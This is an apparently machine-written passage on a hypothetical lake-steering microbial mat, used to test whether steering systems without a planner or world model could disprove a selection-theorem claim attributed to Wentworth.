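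To check this, researchers could remove the mat from some springs and see whether the lakes below drifted. At other springs, they could replace the mat with a pump that replayed the mixes from an earlier year. If those lakes drifted too, that would show that the mat's responses mattered, not just its chemicals. A separate team could then work from a description of the mat to try to spoil a lake, and write down each method before using it.

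Showing that the mat has no model or planner would be much harder. If its cells contained 100 kinds of molecule, there would be about 6 × 10²⁹ ways to divide them into two groups, so nobody could test every boundary. The researchers would need a complete explanation of how the mat works and a prediction that could prove false. If the mat switches at random, about half of its recoveries should take 35 weeks or less, and about 13% should take more than 100 weeks. If it usually recovered within three or four weeks, or recovered faster when an old disturbance returned, something in it would probably be predicting or remembering.

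Cifuentes's theorem about agents that choose at random doesn't apply here, because the mat has only one goal. No one designed the mat; it arose from microbes that fed better when the lake was healthy.

One such mat would be an exception, but a disproof needs exceptions that stay common as steering gets harder, and mats like this one would become rare. With sixteen chemicals and only one right mix, random switching would take more than 1,200 years on average. A critic would do better to look for cases where each chemical helps a little on its own and the effect is visible in the food supply. The mat could then try the sixteen one at a time, keep the changes that helped, and finish in about sixteen weeks. If many distant targets can be reached through separate small improvements like these, systems without a planner could still reach them as they get harder, which would be much closer to the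 disproof Wentworth asked for.
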